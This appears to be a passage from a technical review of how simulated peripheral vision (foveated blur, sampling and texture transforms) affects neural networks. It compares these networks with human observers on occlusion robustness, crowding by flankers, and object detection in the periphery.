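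Results from a smaller network that judged whether a photograph contained a person give some independent support. Human-like blur raised its accuracy from 62.0% to 63.2% at one viewing distance and from 61.8% to 64.0% at another, although blur half as steep did equally well at the first distance. In the journal version, Pramod, Katti and Arun (2022) call the improvement slight. The evidence is stronger for a small benefit from moderate blur around a known object than for the human blur profile being the best possible.

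### Sampling the periphery more sparsely

Blurred images still have as many pixels as sharp ones. Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026), in *FOVI*, instead take fewer samples from the periphery, as the retina does. The density of their samples along a line outwards from the point of gaze is proportional to

$$M(r)=\frac{1}{r+a}$$

where *r* is eccentricity and *a* controls the strength of foveation. In a field 16° across, an *a* of 0.5 makes the samples 17 times as dense at the centre as at the edge. A very large *a* makes them almost uniform. Blauch and colleagues then adapt the network's filters to the uneven spacing, so that each filter covers a wider area in the periphery but keeps its orientation.

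Every network received about 4,096 samples per image, a sixteenth of the pixels in a 256 by 256 image. Matching inputs by number of samples is more transparent than matching them by SSIM, because it does not depend on a theory of image similarity. A network similar to AlexNet was most accurate on ImageNet at *a* = 0.5 and less accurate with stronger foveation or uniform sampling. These networks combined their answers from up to 20 random gaze points near the centre of the image and were not given the object's location.

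Blauch and colleagues also adapted DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model. It is a transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and relates every patch to the others. The smaller version they tested gave these results with a single point of gaze:

| Sampling | Pixels | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 50,176 | 79.4% |
| FOVI, moderate foveation | 3,976 | 70.0% |
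| Uniform, low resolution | 4,096 | 69.3% |
| Log-polar foveation | 4,096 | 64.3% |

With three points of gaze, FOVI reached 73.5% and uniform sampling 72.6%, both well below the full-resolution result. So foveation made slightly better use of a small number of pixels, but it did not make up for those discarded. Blauch and colleagues attribute the benefit in their convolutional networks to the way people take photographs, with the main object near the centre and at a typical size. Photographs with objects near the edges might favour uniform sampling.

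The log-polar method is also foveated, but it did worse than uniform sampling. It arranges the samples in a rectangular grid of angles and distances, which rotates a shape by an amount that depends on its position in the image and makes the pretrained filters less useful. Because the result also depends on how the network receives the samples, a single foveated control cannot represent foveation in general.

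### Blur without a fovea

Blur may help even when it covers the whole image. Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, trained eight network designs on a mixture of sharp and blurred photographs. In their strong-blur condition, each image received a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels, chosen with equal probability. Compared with networks trained only on sharp images, the resulting networks relied more on an object's overall shape and less on its texture, and they were more robust to most types of image damage in a standard test.

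Deza and Konkle's uniform-blur networks, by contrast, trained only on images blurred by the same amount, so their training did not encourage them to learn features that work at several levels of detail. They show what happens when a network loses fine detail altogether, but they are a poor test of blur as a training method.

The foveated-blur networks also did worse than the reference networks, whereas Pramod and colleagues found an advantage for foveated blur. The difference in tasks could explain this, since much of the periphery in a photograph of an object is background, while the periphery in a photograph of a kitchen is part of the kitchen. Deza and Konkle also had to use blur strong enough to match an exaggerated texture distortion, and Pramod and colleagues found that too steep a blur lowers accuracy. The poor result may therefore apply only to strong blur in scenes.

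### Missing controls

None of the four inputs has texture without a fovea. Comparing foveated texture with texture images scrambled equally everywhere would show whether the sharp centre matters. COCO-Periph already contains such images, and the foveated texture transform could produce them with a single region size and mixing coefficient. Without this control, any benefit of foveated texture over the reference might come from texture alone or from its combination with a sharp centre.

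For robustness to occlusion, the most practical alternative is a network trained on photographs with randomly chosen parts covered. Covering parts of a photograph requires no model of human vision and takes almost no computing time. If this network handled occlusion as well as the texture network, engineers would have little reason to use the texture transform, though the texture network might still interest vision scientists.

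The choice of ordinary augmentation could also affect a comparison as much as the choice of transform. An early version of Deza and Konkle's study included networks trained on random crops and on images with a changing point of gaze, but the researchers later moved these to a separate project. In that version, changing the point of gaze made little difference to the foveated networks, while cropping and resizing considerably changed the behaviour of the non-foveated ones.

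A texture network that matches the reference network's accuracy also might not match a network trained on the original photographs, because the reference network's images have lost some fine detail in the encoder and decoder.

Deza and Konkle tested the texture transform at only one scaling factor and matched the blur to it with one measure. A stronger test would use several scaling factors and match the blur at each, once by SSIM and once by LPIPS or DISTS. If the texture networks did better under both kinds of match, the choice of measure could not easily explain their advantage.

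## Testing robustness to occlusion

An occlusion test hides part of an image and measures how much accuracy a network loses. Deza and Konkle ran several such tests on their scene-recognition networks. Texture-trained networks did better in some tests and worse in others, depending mostly on whether the image was covered before or after the transform and which networks they were compared with.

### Covering an image in steps

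Deza and Konkle covered parts of scenes in four ways. A grey square hid the centre in the scotoma condition, named after the medical term for a blind patch in the visual field. A grey frame hid the surround in the glaucoma condition, named after an eye disease that usually damages peripheral vision first. In the other two conditions, a grey area advanced from left to right or from top to bottom. The square came in eight sizes, and the frame hid the same proportions of the image. In an image 256 pixels wide, for example, a central square 181 pixels across hides half the area, and a frame around that square hides the other half.

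Plotting accuracy against the covered share gives a curve that starts at the network's accuracy on whole images and falls towards chance, which is 5% with 20 categories. The area under the curve summarises it in one number. With *n* equal steps from nothing covered to everything covered, the area equals the average accuracy

$$\bar{A}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{A_i+A_{i+1}}{2}$$

where *A*ᵢ is the accuracy at step *i*. A network that starts higher usually has a larger area even if it loses the same share of its accuracy. van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, therefore divide the area by the starting accuracy *A*₀, so that a network whose accuracy never falls scores 1. (Their printed formula divides the sum by *n* − 1, which would put such a network slightly above 1.) Two invented networks show the difference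 this makes:

| Share covered | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area | Area / starting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 80% | 72% | 60% | 36% | 5% | 52.6% | 0.66 |
| Network B | 60% | 54% | 45% | 27% | 5% | 39.6% | 0.66 |

Network A's area is 13 points larger, but only because A was better to begin with.

Dividing by the starting accuracy can also mislead. Van Woerden and colleagues gave one network a new final layer, trained on their own photographs of military vehicles. Accuracy on whole images rose from 55.6% to 88.0%, while the normalised area for small scattered dots, which imitate snow, fell from 54.0% to 36.0%. By the normalised measure the network became much less robust, but its average accuracy with the dots, found by multiplying the two figures, rose slightly from 30.0% to 31.7%.

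A weak network's accuracy can stay almost flat as more of an object is hidden, because it has little accuracy to lose. *PoseBench* (2026), which tests how well the features of vision networks capture an object's pose, gives this explanation for DeiT III, a family of networks that scored between 0.53 and 0.57 at every level of visibility (the maximum is 1).

### Before or after the transform

The June 2020 version of Deza and Konkle's study, which did not yet include the blur controls, compared foveated texture networks with standard networks, whose images had no texture distortion. Which networks had the larger area under the curve depended on whether the grey square was placed over the centre of the image before or after the transform. When the square was added before the transform, the foveated networks' area was larger by 3.1. When it was added afterwards, their area was smaller by 2.8.

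Deza and Konkle attributed the foveated networks' advantage to the transform, which partly fills in the covered area. For example, if the edge of the grey square is 10° from the point of gaze and the scaling factor is 0.4, a pooling region centred on that edge runs from 8° to 12°, so about half of it is grey and half shows the scene. The transform matches its noise to statistics of the whole region, so some of the scene's texture appears inside the square. If the whole border shifted inwards from 10° to 8°, the plain grey area would shrink by about a third.

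The transform only extends the texture of the visible surroundings and cannot recover what the square hides. This may help with a forest or an ocean, where the hidden part probably looks much the same as the rest. In a photograph of an object, it might extend the background over the object.

Covering the image after the transform lets information leak the other way. The transform has already mixed features from both sides of what becomes the square's edge, so traces of the hidden area remain outside it. A blur leaks too, but mostly over a few pixels, whereas the texture transform can carry features across a whole pooling region. Covering the same area both before and after the transform would prevent both leaks.

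Whether to cover part of the image before or after the transform depends on the question. Covering the photograph first is the realistic test of a complete system, because a tree in front of a house is there before any processing begins. Filling-in is a real benefit in that test, although it comes from the transform, not from what the network learned. Covering the transformed image is better for studying the learned network, because it keeps the transform from being affected by the occluder.

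When the grey frame covered the surround, the foveated and standard networks trained without augmentation did not differ significantly. Deza and Konkle reported that augmentation amplified the differences. However, the foveated networks were augmented with a changing point of gaze and the standard networks with random crops, so the augmented comparison does not separate the effect of foveation from that of the augmentation method.

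### What the 2021 comparison shows

In the 2021 versions, which include the blur controls, Deza and Konkle covered the images after the transform, to test what the second stage had learned. (One sentence in their conference submission still puts the square before the transforms, but the surrounding text and the caption contradict it, so it is probably left over from the earlier draft.)

The texture networks were more accurate than both kinds of blur network, whether the grey area covered the centre or the surround. Their curves were close to those of the reference networks. Deza and Konkle's phrase "greater robustness to occlusion" therefore refers to a comparison with networks trained on blurred images. Training on texture avoided most of the harm done by training on strongly blurred images, but it did not make networks better at recognising partly hidden scenes than training on the same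 scenes without the texture transform.

The comparison with the reference networks may also hide a small deficit. The 2021 versions describe the two groups as nearly equivalent but give no areas, so a difference like the earlier −2.8 could remain. It would look minor beside the much larger gap between texture and blur.

Part of that larger gap comes from the blur networks' lower accuracy on whole images, because Deza and Konkle did not divide the curves by the starting accuracy. The imperfect SSIM match between the inputs may also account for some of it.

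The sharp edge of the grey square may have added to the blur networks' difficulties. The uniform-blur networks had never seen a sharp edge in training, so pasting the square onto a blurred scene introduced an unfamiliar feature as well as hiding part of the scene, whereas the texture networks had seen sharp contours throughout their training images. Blurring the square's edge by the same amount as the scene would show how much this matters.

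### Two scenes in one image

A second experiment tested which part of the image the networks rely on. Deza and Konkle put one scene in the centre and a scene from another category around it, such as an aquarium surrounded by badlands. They varied how much of the image each scene occupied and recorded how often the networks classified the image as each category. The two accuracy curves cross at the size where the centre and the surround have equal influence. If they cross when the central scene is small, the network has a strong centre bias.

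Both kinds of foveated network, texture and blur, had a stronger centre bias than the reference and uniform-blur networks, so texture isn't needed to produce the bias. The two foveated inputs share a sharp centre and a degraded surround. Deza and Konkle suggest that uneven coding may serve to make a visual system attend to the centre rather than rely on the whole field unnecessarily. At a reviewer's suggestion, they added another version of the test with square regions to check the bias.

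It is less clear that the networks learned this bias. The researchers combined the scenes after the transform, so in the foveated images the central scene was sharp and the surrounding one was distorted. Even a network that gave equal weight to every position might favor the sharper scene. Testing the foveated networks on pairs of undistorted scenes would show whether the bias was learned or came from the difference in sharpness. This test is feasible for the texture networks because they classify undistorted images accurately.

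Deza and Konkle compare the bias with human scene recognition, but the human evidence is mixed. In *Modeling the Contribution of Central Versus Peripheral Vision* (2016), people saw either a central disc of a scene or only the area outside it. Peripheral vision was more useful than central vision for reaching the highest accuracy. They also never had to choose between two conflicting scenes, so the results cannot show which one they would have named.

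A network that relies on the centre should lose more than other networks when a square hides the centre, and less when a frame hides the surround. The June 2020 deficit of 2.8 fits the first prediction. The second has less support, since the foveated networks had no significant advantage when the frame covered the surround. A test that covers only the centre will tend to favour networks without a centre bias, and the opposite is true of a test that covers only the surround.

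### Centre bias from padding

An ordinary convolutional network can also favour the centre because of how it handles image edges. A three-by-three filter covers an interior pixel at nine positions, but it can cover a corner pixel at only one without extending past the image. Most networks therefore add a border of zeros, called zero padding, which raises the number of positions for the corner pixel to four. Alsallakh, Adkins and colleagues (2021) explain in *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?* that padding reduces the imbalance but does not remove it, and that further layers multiply it. After two such layers, a pixel well inside the image has 81 paths to the output.

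The imbalance also spreads inwards, especially when a network shrinks its maps between layers, because one step in a smaller map corresponds to several pixels of the original. Alsallakh and colleagues calculate that in ResNet-50, a 50-layer relative of ResNet18, it reaches 180 pixels from the edge. The same calculation for ResNet18 gives

$$4\times(4+2\times(3+2\times(3+2\times3)))=184$$

where the 4 and the 3s count the ordinary filter layers in each of the network's four blocks, and the multipliers account for the shrinking of the maps. Deza and Konkle's images were 256 pixels wide, so every pixel was within 128 pixels of an edge and none had the maximum number of paths.

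An image width of 256 pixels can also move the favoured area off-centre. In ResNet-50, this width makes each layer that shrinks the map skip the padding on the right and at the bottom, which shifts the favoured area up and to the left. A width of 257 avoids this. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) identifies padding as the main source of spatial bias in the maps that convolutional networks compute, and shows that it can suppress responses to small objects in certain places. The paper also lists ResNet18 among the networks with uneven padding.

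Padding does not explain why Deza and Konkle's foveated networks had a stronger centre bias than the others, because networks of the same design have the same padding whatever images they train on. Padding matters more when comparing two designs, or when comparing how much accuracy one network loses when the centre or the edge of the image is hidden. The number of paths from a pixel to the output is only a rough guide to the pixel's influence, since training can give more weight to the paths that remain near the edge.

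Circular padding joins the left edge of the image to the right and the top to the bottom, so every pixel has the same number of paths through the same filter cells. It also puts unrelated parts of the image, such as sky and ground, next to each other. Retraining with circular padding would still help show whether a centre bias comes from the images or the network design.

### Transformers and newer convolutional networks

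Deza and Konkle used AlexNet and ResNet18, which are old designs. Several studies have found transformers more robust to occlusion than convolutional networks, but the size of the advantage depends on what covers the object. van Woerden and colleagues compared two versions of CLIP, a system trained to match images with their captions. One version uses a ResNet and the other a transformer. Both recognised 34.8% of uncovered vehicles, which makes their normalised areas easy to compare:

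| Grey occluder | ResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Area advancing from one side | 72.2% | 74.8% |
| Six vertical bars | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Randomly chosen grid squares | 48.9% | 64.5% |
| Thin streaks, like rain | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Small dots, like snow | 38.2% | 60.0% |

The two versions were about equally robust when a solid area advanced across the image, but the transformer was much more robust to rain and snow. A solid area leaves the rest of the vehicle intact, whereas streaks and dots interrupt contours everywhere. Heat maps showed which image regions influenced the transformer's answers. These regions began to shift into the background when streaks covered only 20% of the image, but stayed on the visible part of the vehicle when the occluder was a solid area.

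van Woerden and colleagues ran each test only once, with about 30 test photographs for each of the 18 vehicle types, so the small differences in the table are unreliable. The gaps of 22 points for rain and snow are much harder to attribute to chance. Deza and Konkle used only solid grey areas, the kind of occluder for which these two designs hardly differed. Their tests therefore cannot show whether texture training helps with branches, fences or rain.

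*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) notes that the advantage of transformers can depend strongly on the particular architecture and how it was trained. In *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) found transformers far more robust to striped occluders than standard convolutional networks such as ResNet. However, ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that uses design choices from transformers, was about as robust as the transformers.

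The colour of the occluder also matters. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) covered parts of 80 photographs of objects with stripes that were black, the colour of the object, or the colour of the scene behind it. Older convolutional networks did worst with black stripes and best with scene-coloured ones. Two of the three transformers showed a small effect in the opposite direction, while the third, Swin, behaved more like the older convolutional networks.

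In the same study, 165 people saw a striped photograph for 150 milliseconds, then a whole one, and judged whether the objects were of the same kind. They were right 87.4% of the time with black stripes, 87.1% with object-coloured stripes and 85.5% with scene-coloured stripes, compared with 93.0% when the first photograph had no stripes. Among the three colours, only the difference between black and scene-coloured stripes was statistically significant. The networks had to choose among 1,000 categories, so the order of the colours can be compared between people and networks, but the accuracy cannot. For networks like AlexNet and ResNet18, a result obtained with a neutral grey square may therefore not hold for an occluder that matches the scene.

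King and colleagues also covered a random patch of each training image, a control missing from Deza and Konkle's study. They trained ResNet18 on small photographs, then tested it on photographs covered with patches in colours taken from the image.

| Training images | Accuracy on whole images | Accuracy with coloured patches |
|---|---|---|
| No patches | 65.5% | 61.6% |
| Black patches | 66.6% | 62.3% |
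| Coloured patches | 66.9% | 65.7% |

Training with coloured patches removed most of the loss, while training with black patches barely helped. The gain of about four points matters for peripheral transforms because Deza and Konkle's texture networks only roughly matched their reference network. But the two experiments used different images and tasks, so their results can't be used to rank the methods.

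*Exposure to naturalistic occlusion promotes generalized, human-like robustness in deep neural networks* compared training with two kinds of occluder, geometric shapes and objects cut out of photographs, in both convolutional networks and transformers. Networks trained with geometric shapes remained vulnerable to natural occluders and resembled the 30 human participants less closely than networks trained with natural occluders. One explanation is that people learn to separate objects from one another as well as recognise fragments. A plain grey square requires little such separation, because it has no parts that a network could mistake for the object behind it.

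*Visual Recognition Models for Scenes of Partial Object Occlusion* (2025) uses real occluders instead of artificial ones. Its dataset, IRUO, has tens of thousands of images labelled with how much of the object is hidden. None of these studies trained networks on simulated peripheral vision, so it remains unknown whether texture transforms make transformers more robust to occlusion, or make any network more robust to natural occluders.

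### A protocol for an occlusion test

1. Train at least these networks from the same sets of starting filters: texture, reference, blur, and one trained on photographs with randomly placed patches in colours from the image. Use about ten sets, as Deza and Konkle did.
2. Run the test with the occluder added before the transform, after it, and both before and after. If an advantage disappears when the same area is covered again after the transform, filling-in is the likely cause. Soften the occluder's edge in a separate run for the blur networks.
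3. Cover the centre, the surround and each of the four sides, with equal areas at every step. Then scatter the same total area across the image in small pieces.
4. Use grey, scene-coloured and natural occluders, and keep at least one type out of all the training images. Check that natural occluders don't belong to any category the network has to name.
5. Publish the accuracy at every step, including the accuracy on whole images, together with the plain area and a normalised one. To allow for guessing, subtract the chance level *c* from the average accuracy and from the starting accuracy before dividing:

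$$R=\frac{\bar{A}-c}{A_0-c}$$

6. Leave *R* out for any network whose starting accuracy is close to chance, since a small error in *A*₀ would then change the result greatly.
7. Give the difference between texture and reference separately from the difference between texture and blur, each with its variation across the sets of starting filters.

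## Testing performance in clutter

Experiments that test networks in clutter keep the whole object in view. Some use letters and digits with flankers, as in human crowding research, and others use photographs of everyday scenes. Only the experiments with photographs included networks trained on texture-like images that simulate peripheral vision. The flanker experiments show how ordinary networks fail in clutter and how these failures differ from human crowding.

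### Digits beside flankers

Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, trained small convolutional networks to recognise the handwritten digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, each shown alone. They then added flankers (odd digits, letters in various typefaces or handwritten characters from other alphabets). Accuracy fell as the flankers came closer, and two flankers reduced it at least as much as one.

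Moving the target and its flankers together away from the centre made almost no difference, because an ordinary convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. Nearby flankers therefore impair recognition in these networks, but the effect does not follow Bouma's rule, under which the critical spacing grows with eccentricity.

Odd digits hurt performance more than foreign characters did, which fits the finding that flankers cause more crowding in humans when they resemble the target. Typeface letters hurt performance the most, although they look least like handwritten digits. About 40% of the pixels in the letter images are white, compared with 20% for the other flankers, so the letters probably activate more of the network's filters.

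One remedy is to include flankers in the training images. Networks trained with an odd digit 120 pixels to each side of the target recognised targets in that arrangement even better than isolated ones. With the flankers at 240 pixels, accuracy fell below that for isolated targets, although wider spacing should be easier. Volokitin and colleagues conclude that a network would need training on every possible arrangement, which is impractical. But the training images used only one spacing, so their evidence supports a narrower conclusion. A network trained on many random spacings might cope better with new ones.

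They also tested a network with a fovea. It takes 11 square crops around the centre of the image, from 60 pixels wide up to the full 1,920, and resizes each to 60 by 60 pixels, so only the centre keeps fine detail. This network recognised digits among flankers, and even digits pasted into photographs of places, as long as the digit was near the centre. The ordinary network could not recognise the digits in photographs at all.

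The sizes of the crops explain much of this advantage. The digits and the third crop are all 120 pixels wide, so a digit at the centre fills that crop and flankers 120 pixels away lie just outside it. The ordinary network receives the whole image shrunk to 60 by 60 pixels, which leaves the digit less than 4 pixels wide. The two networks therefore differ greatly in resolution as well as in foveation. The advantage also disappeared when the researchers adjusted the brightness of the crops so that the small central ones no longer dominated. Cropping out the clutter is sensible, and people do something similar when they move their eyes, but it does not help with an object still in the periphery.

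### Letters and the pattern of errors

Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019), in *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks*, followed human experiments more closely. They trained three network designs to recognise eight letters, always 56 pixels to one side of the centre of a 224-pixel image. The letters appeared alone during training. In the tests, flankers appeared at angles all around the target, 25 to 45 pixels from it, centre to centre.

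Five copies of the smallest network, a relative of AlexNet, averaged 97% correct on isolated letters. A single flanker reduced this to 35% or lower (chance was 12.5%), and accuracy hardly recovered as the flanker moved away. From tests at distances up to 45 pixels, Lonnqvist and colleagues extrapolated that interference would end at about 218 pixels, almost the width of the image. In people, Bouma's rule puts the limit at just under 30 pixels, half the target's distance from the centre. The extrapolation is rough, but the networks were clearly far more sensitive to distant flankers than people are.

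DenseNet-121, a much deeper network, coped better. It recognised 96% of isolated letters, 95% of letters with one flanker in the upper half of the area around the target, and 89% with one in the lower half. Two flankers did more harm than one, as in people, but the harm continued beyond Bouma's limit. Apart from distance, the errors differed from human crowding in several ways:

| Condition | People | Networks |
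|---|---|---|
| Larger letters at the same spacing | Little change | Accuracy changes, but not in a consistent direction |
| White flankers around a black target, or the reverse | Much less crowding | No consistent change |
| Flanker on the far side of the target from the centre | More harmful than one on the near side | Less harmful than one on the near side |
| Flanker on the line through the centre and the target | More harmful than one at right angles to it | The same, but a weaker effect |
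| Wrong answers | Often the name of a flanker | A flanker's name hardly more often than any other letter |

The networks' training helps explain these differences. The area around the target letter was always blank in training, so the networks never had to ignore a second letter. People have years of practice reading crowded pages, and the experimenter tells them which letter to name. On average, the networks named the flanker only 0.0125 percentage points more often than any other wrong letter. They would have named it often if they had simply failed to learn which letter was the target. Unfamiliar shapes near the target seem to have disrupted their answers more generally.

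Training images also affected where flankers impaired letter recognition most, even images that contained none of the test letters. The networks had learned to recognise two categories of outdoor scene alongside the letters, and Lonnqvist and colleagues suspected that the lower half of the scene photographs held more useful information. When they trained a network with the scenes upside down, the difference in crowding between the upper and lower halves almost disappeared.

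### Flankers that ought to help

People judge the offset of a vernier more accurately inside a row of seven squares than inside a single square, and texture models with fixed pooling regions fail to reproduce this. In *Crowding reveals fundamental differences in local vs. global processing*, Doerig, Bornet and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks trained on photographs would do better. They kept AlexNet's filters fixed and trained a small decoder for each layer to classify the vernier's offset as left or right from that layer's activity.

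In the training images, the vernier and the flankers appeared together but never overlapped. In the test images, the vernier was inside the arrangement of flankers, as it is for human observers. The test set had 6,400 images of each of the 72 arrangements.

The decoders did well with the vernier alone and worse with one flanker. More flankers of the same shape reduced accuracy further or left it unchanged. Accuracy depended on the shape and number of flankers but not on their arrangement. ResNet50 gave similar results, as did a version of it trained to rely less on texture. Other researchers had trained that version on photographs with swapped surface textures, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, so that only shape remained a reliable clue.

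The researchers then moved a small patch of noise across each display and recorded how it changed the decoder's answer. Covering the vernier usually lowered accuracy, and covering nearby parts of the flanker raised it. Covering anything further away generally had no effect, whereas people's judgements depend on the whole row.

Doerig and colleagues argue that feedforward networks, which pass information only from earlier layers to later ones, cannot produce uncrowding because each layer mixes in more information from the flankers. They report that networks trained directly on verniers and flankers also failed. Capsule networks, which repeatedly sort elements into groups, reproduced the human pattern.

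The evidence is strong for the networks tested, but the claim about all feedforward networks goes beyond it. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025) found that feedforward convolutional networks can learn to link separate edges into one contour as people do. This shows that these networks can learn at least one kind of grouping, although linking edges is not the same as uncrowding.

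The argument about local mixing applies less directly to transformers, in which every image patch can influence every other patch from the first layer. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2024) provides test images that include crowding and uncrowding displays. It reports results for 15 networks, some of them transformers, on 9 of its 30 experiments, but crowding is not among the 9.

In *Divergent Developmental Trajectories of Visual Acuity and Crowding*, Arslan, Yildirim-Keleş and Toprak (2026) built a network with foveated sampling and varied its later layers to imitate a child's development. The critical spacing for crowding changed while acuity stayed the same. Their conference abstract reports that larger pooling reduced the critical spacing, whereas the summary-statistic account predicts the opposite. The abstract gives no measurements that would help explain the discrepancy.

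### Dense and overlapping text

*How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) reports that vision-language models also make more reading errors when text is denser, across 192 combinations of layout and resolution. It measures density as the number of lines of text per transformer patch. A patch covering several lines has to represent them together, much as a pooling region does, but patches are the same size everywhere, so they produce no equivalent of eccentricity.

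Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, printed the two halves of eight-letter English words on top of each other, one half in red and the other in green. Human readers identified every word, while the best model, GPT-5, identified 20%. The test is only loosely related to crowding, because the letters overlap and readers look straight at them. But readers must group the letters by colour, so the test may involve a weakness similar to the one in the vernier experiments. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not apply to current models.

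### Finding objects in peripheral scenes

Results from letters on blank backgrounds may not carry over to real scenes. Ringer, Coy and colleagues (2021) note in *Investigating Visual Crowding of Objects in Complex Real-World Scenes* that a scene's context helps people recognise objects and so may weaken crowding.

Harrington and colleagues compared people and networks on photographs from COCO. They chose detection because people can often guess what an object is from the rest of the scene, even when the object is hidden. They selected 26 photographs that each contained one labelled example of some kind of object, such as a wine glass. They made a matching photograph without the object by erasing it and filling the gap with an image-generation program.

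Ten people took part. An eye tracker checked that they kept looking at a cross 5°, 10°, 15° or 20° from the object, and arrows pointed to the object's location. The two photographs then appeared in turn, each for 0.4 seconds and followed by half a second of noise. Participants said whether the object had appeared or disappeared. They saw all 26 pairs ten times at each of the four eccentricities, or 1,040 trials per person.

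Participants did well at 5° and gradually worse further out. They fell to chance on only about 30% of the images and could still detect a few objects easily at 20°. Those objects tended to differ in colour from their background and to have little around them.

### The same test for a detector

An object detector draws boxes on an image and gives each box a category and a confidence score for whether it contains an object. To test detectors the same way, Harrington and colleagues made ten uniform TTM versions of each photograph at each eccentricity. Ten versions with the object and ten without it give 100 possible pairs.

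TTM can move an object, so the researchers padded the target's labelled box by half the width of a pooling region. For example, with a scaling factor of 0.5, a pooling region at 15° is 120 pixels wide, so the padding is 60 pixels. A detected box counted if at least 75% of its area lay inside the padded box. The program added up the scores of all the boxes that counted, whatever their category, and chose the image with the higher total.

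Suppose the detector finds three boxes inside the padded area in the image with the object, with scores of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05, for a total of 0.60. A fourth box scores 0.30 but doesn't count because it lies only half inside. If the boxes inside the area in the image without the object score 0.25 and 0.20, their total is lower, at 0.45, and the detector gets the trial right. If the totals were equal, it would get half a point.

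These rules favour the detectors. The researchers chose only photographs in which a standard detector had found the object without the transform. They ignored the predicted categories because people could also succeed by noticing that something was there, and they added up the scores because this gave the detectors better results than taking the highest score.

A drawback of adding up scores is that a chair beside the target contributes to both totals, and by different amounts, because each transformed copy is scrambled differently. Ties were also fairly common. The standard detector found nothing in either image in 2.7% of pairs at 5° and 13.7% at 15°.

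### Critical eccentricity

Harrington and colleagues summarised each image's results with a falling S-shaped curve. If *p* is the proportion of correct answers at eccentricity *E*, the curve is

$$p(E)=0.5+0.5\left[1-\Phi\left(\frac{E-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the middle. The curve therefore falls from perfect performance to the 50% that guessing would give. At *E* = *μ* it passes through 75%, so *μ* is the critical eccentricity. A smaller *σ* makes the fall steeper.

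Suppose an observer is correct 92% of the time at 10° and 58% at 20°. Subtracting 0.5 from each proportion and doubling the result gives 0.84 and 0.16, the values of 1 − Φ one standard deviation (*σ*) below and above the mean (*μ*). So *μ* is 15° and *σ* is 5°. The table compares this hypothetical observer with a hypothetical detector whose *μ* is 8° and *σ* is 2°.

| | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
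| Observer (*μ* = 15°, *σ* = 5°) | 99% | 92% | 75% | 58% |
| Detector (*μ* = 8°, *σ* = 2°) | 97% | 58% | 50% | 50% |

Many detectors did well at 5° eccentricity but dropped abruptly to chance farther out, while people declined gradually. On average, people's critical eccentricity was more than 5° higher than that of any detector. Among the pretrained detectors, the two closest to people were from the DINO family, and they were also the most accurate on ordinary photographs.

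The results are stronger evidence that humans outperform the networks than of how large the gap is. When people can still see an object easily at 20°, the critical eccentricity lies beyond the tested range, so its estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The researchers also excluded two of the 26 images because the curve fitted them poorly.

### What training on peripheral images changed

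The team also measured average precision (AP) on the full COCO-Periph validation set. To calculate AP, a program ranks a detector's boxes by confidence and tracks what share are correct as it works down the list. COCO's version averages this share from the point where no objects have been found to the point where all have, and over several standards for how closely a box must fit. A perfect detector scores 100.

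| Detector | Original | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO with FocalNet-Large | 58.4 | 51.6 | 44.4 | 20.2 | 15.0 |
| DINO with Swin-Tiny | 51.3 | 44.0 | 34.1 | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| Faster-RCNN | 36.7 | 29.4 | 19.9 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Faster-RCNN, fine-tuned on all eccentricities | 36.1 | 31.8 | 27.7 | 13.9 | 10.8 |
| Faster-RCNN, newly trained on all eccentricities | 33.8 | 30.5 | 28.1 | 15.8 | 12.7 |

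Faster-RCNN is a widely used detector, here built on ResNet-50. The pretrained version kept 16% of its original AP at 15°, while the newly trained version kept 47%.

These scores exaggerate the detectors' failures because they are still measured against the outlines from the original photographs. If a 100-pixel-wide object moves 50 pixels sideways, a perfect box around its new position shares only 50 pixels of width with the old outline, out of the 150 they cover together. That 33% overlap is below COCO's most lenient requirement of 50%. Some of the gain from training might also come from learning where the original outlines tend to be, rather than from detecting the objects better. The two-image test is fairer because its padded boxes allow for movement.

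Training also helped in that test. The newly trained detector's critical eccentricity was nearly 5° higher than the pretrained version's, though still well below the human value. It was trained on 55,000 photographs at each of the four eccentricities and 55,000 untransformed ones. Its training started with a ResNet-50 that could already classify ordinary photographs. Fine-tuning, which started from a fully trained detector and changed it more slowly, helped less.

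The researchers also tested recognition separately from localisation. They gave Faster-RCNN the padded box and compared the probability it assigned to the correct category in the two images. The newly trained detector did worse than the pretrained one. Training had apparently made it better at detecting that an object was present, but not at identifying it.

Harrington and colleagues point out that peripheral vision helps guide the next eye movement, which requires knowing where things are more than what they are. But the result may simply be because the new detector learned the categories less well. It trained on fewer than half of COCO's 118,000 untransformed photographs and was also less accurate on ordinary images.

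### Why the detectors fell behind

The transform might have removed information that people still have in the periphery. To check this, Harrington and colleagues had five people, two of them experts, look directly at the transformed images. Their accuracy closely followed that of the people who had seen the originals in the periphery. The transformed images therefore contained enough information for the task, but the detectors failed to use it.

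In the main experiment, people compared two photographs that differed only in the object, so they might have noticed a change without detecting an object. The control also answers this objection. TTM scrambles each photograph separately, so the transformed photographs differ all over, and people still did about as well. Five participants are too few to measure small differences reliably, but a drop as large as the detectors' would have been obvious.

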